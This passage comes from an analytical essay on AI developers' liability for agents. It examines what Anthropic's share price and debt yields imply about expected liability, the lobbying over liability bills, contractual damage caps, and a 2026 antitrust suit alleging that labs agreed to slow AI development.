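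Investors evidently didn't think agent liability made the company a bad purchase at $83, but the price shows little about how much liability they expected. Anthropic set its range after publishing the warning, so the range already reflected investors' reaction to it. The rise above the range shows only that demand was stronger than the company and its banks had expected a week earlier. California sued OpenAI during that week, but the rise is still weak evidence of how much liability investors expected, because they might have seen the suit as a threat to all developers or as good news for OpenAI's main rival.

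The effect of liability on Anthropic's share price would also be hard to see, because revenue growth, interest rates and opinions of its latest model can all move the price by far more than liability on the scale calculated earlier. If investors expected the $3.4 billion a year from that calculation to continue forever, it would reduce Anthropic's value by about $34 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent, or roughly 2 to 3 percent of the company's value at listing, depending on which shares are counted. At one point on the first day of trading, the shares were more than 30 percent above the listing price, according to A News.

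The share price also leaves out part of the harm. Like a judgment-proof developer, shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, further damage to outsiders doesn't add to their losses.

The yield on Anthropic's debt may be more informative, because lenders receive only the agreed interest however fast the company grows, so they care mainly about whether it will fail. thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, which it would repay after its other borrowing, at around 8.5 percent. If a safe government bond yielded 4.5 percent, the extra 4 points would compensate a lender for roughly a 4 percent chance each year of losing everything. If lenders expected to recover part of their money, the same yield could reflect a higher chance of failure.

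The developer in the earlier calculation would do better selling tools instead of agents only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe was above 3.5 percent. For lenders to expect a rate that high, they would have to attribute most of Anthropic's risk of failure to agents. Its $900 billion in commitments to suppliers is a more obvious danger, and lenders usually demand some extra yield just for taking a risk. There is therefore no sign in the debt market that lenders expect ruinous agent liability at anywhere near that rate.

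### Lobbying and contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed about liability bills. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked lawmakers to drop most of the enforcement allowed before any harm occurred, and instead to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he vetoed it.

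OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed again in April 2026, when OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. Under the bill's safe harbour, a developer that had published safety reports would not be liable for an AI disaster that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. No large developer appears to have endorsed strict liability.

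For a developer that met the conditions, such a shield would remove most of the expected liability in the earlier calculation. Assuming the severe losses were physical damage, the total would fall from $3.4 billion a year to the $0.5 billion for ordinary claims. OpenAI's support for the bill is therefore a sign that it takes liability seriously, but lobbying is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if liability doesn't threaten the agent business. A campaign with a 1 percent chance of saving $2.9 billion a year would be worth up to $29 million for the first year's savings alone.

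Both companies have also supported national safety rules. When Amodei proposed in September that developers slow down, Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent requirements. Such a framework could reduce liability even without provisions on damages, because a developer that had followed a federal standard would find it easier to show reasonable care.

AI companies were already limiting their liability by contract before agents became common. OpenAI's standard consumer terms cap what a user can claim at the last twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so someone paying $20 a month can recover at most $240. Because the companies adopted caps like this for chatbots, the caps are weak evidence of how they regard agents. The updated terms described by Dickinson Wright, which make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, are stronger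 evidence. Astra's review prompts could also shift some blame to users.

Large customers can more easily resist these terms, partly because they can threaten to leave. A News reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2.2 billion a year each. Under a cap of twelve months' fees, a customer of that size could claim up to $2.2 billion, while the company in the earlier example could claim only $60,000.

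Developers have accepted liability when sales depended on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, because customers worried about being sued. If customers start to worry as much about damage caused by agents, developers may have to offer similar protection, which would give them a more direct financial reason to add safeguards.

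### The suit over an alleged agreement to slow down

Competition limits how far one developer will slow down alone. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting outside evaluators but making any broader slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. thezvi also identifies AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, because the company says it would lose to its rivals without it. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business pressure. That promise would be much easier to keep if OpenAI and Google slowed down too.

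Developers that agree to slow down together also risk antitrust suits. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California, according to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026). They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

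The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for cooperation on a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

The companies can argue that agreeing with an essay does not amount to an agreement to restrict a product. Antitrust plaintiffs normally have to prove more than similar behaviour, since rivals may slow down independently for the same reason. They would also have to show what subscribers lost by not getting a better model, which is difficult when nobody has released one.

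Even a small loss per subscriber could add up, because American antitrust law triples the damages. Suppose 10 million people paid $20 a month, and a slowdown made a year's subscription 5 percent less valuable. Each person would have lost $12, for a total of $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. That is a small amount for companies of this size, but no court appears to have awarded any damages yet for harm done by an agent.

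The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so OpenAI's pauses would not break the law as they describe it. Their suit discourages rivals from accepting the same limits, which is the kind of restraint that costs each developer least. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. A law requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other.
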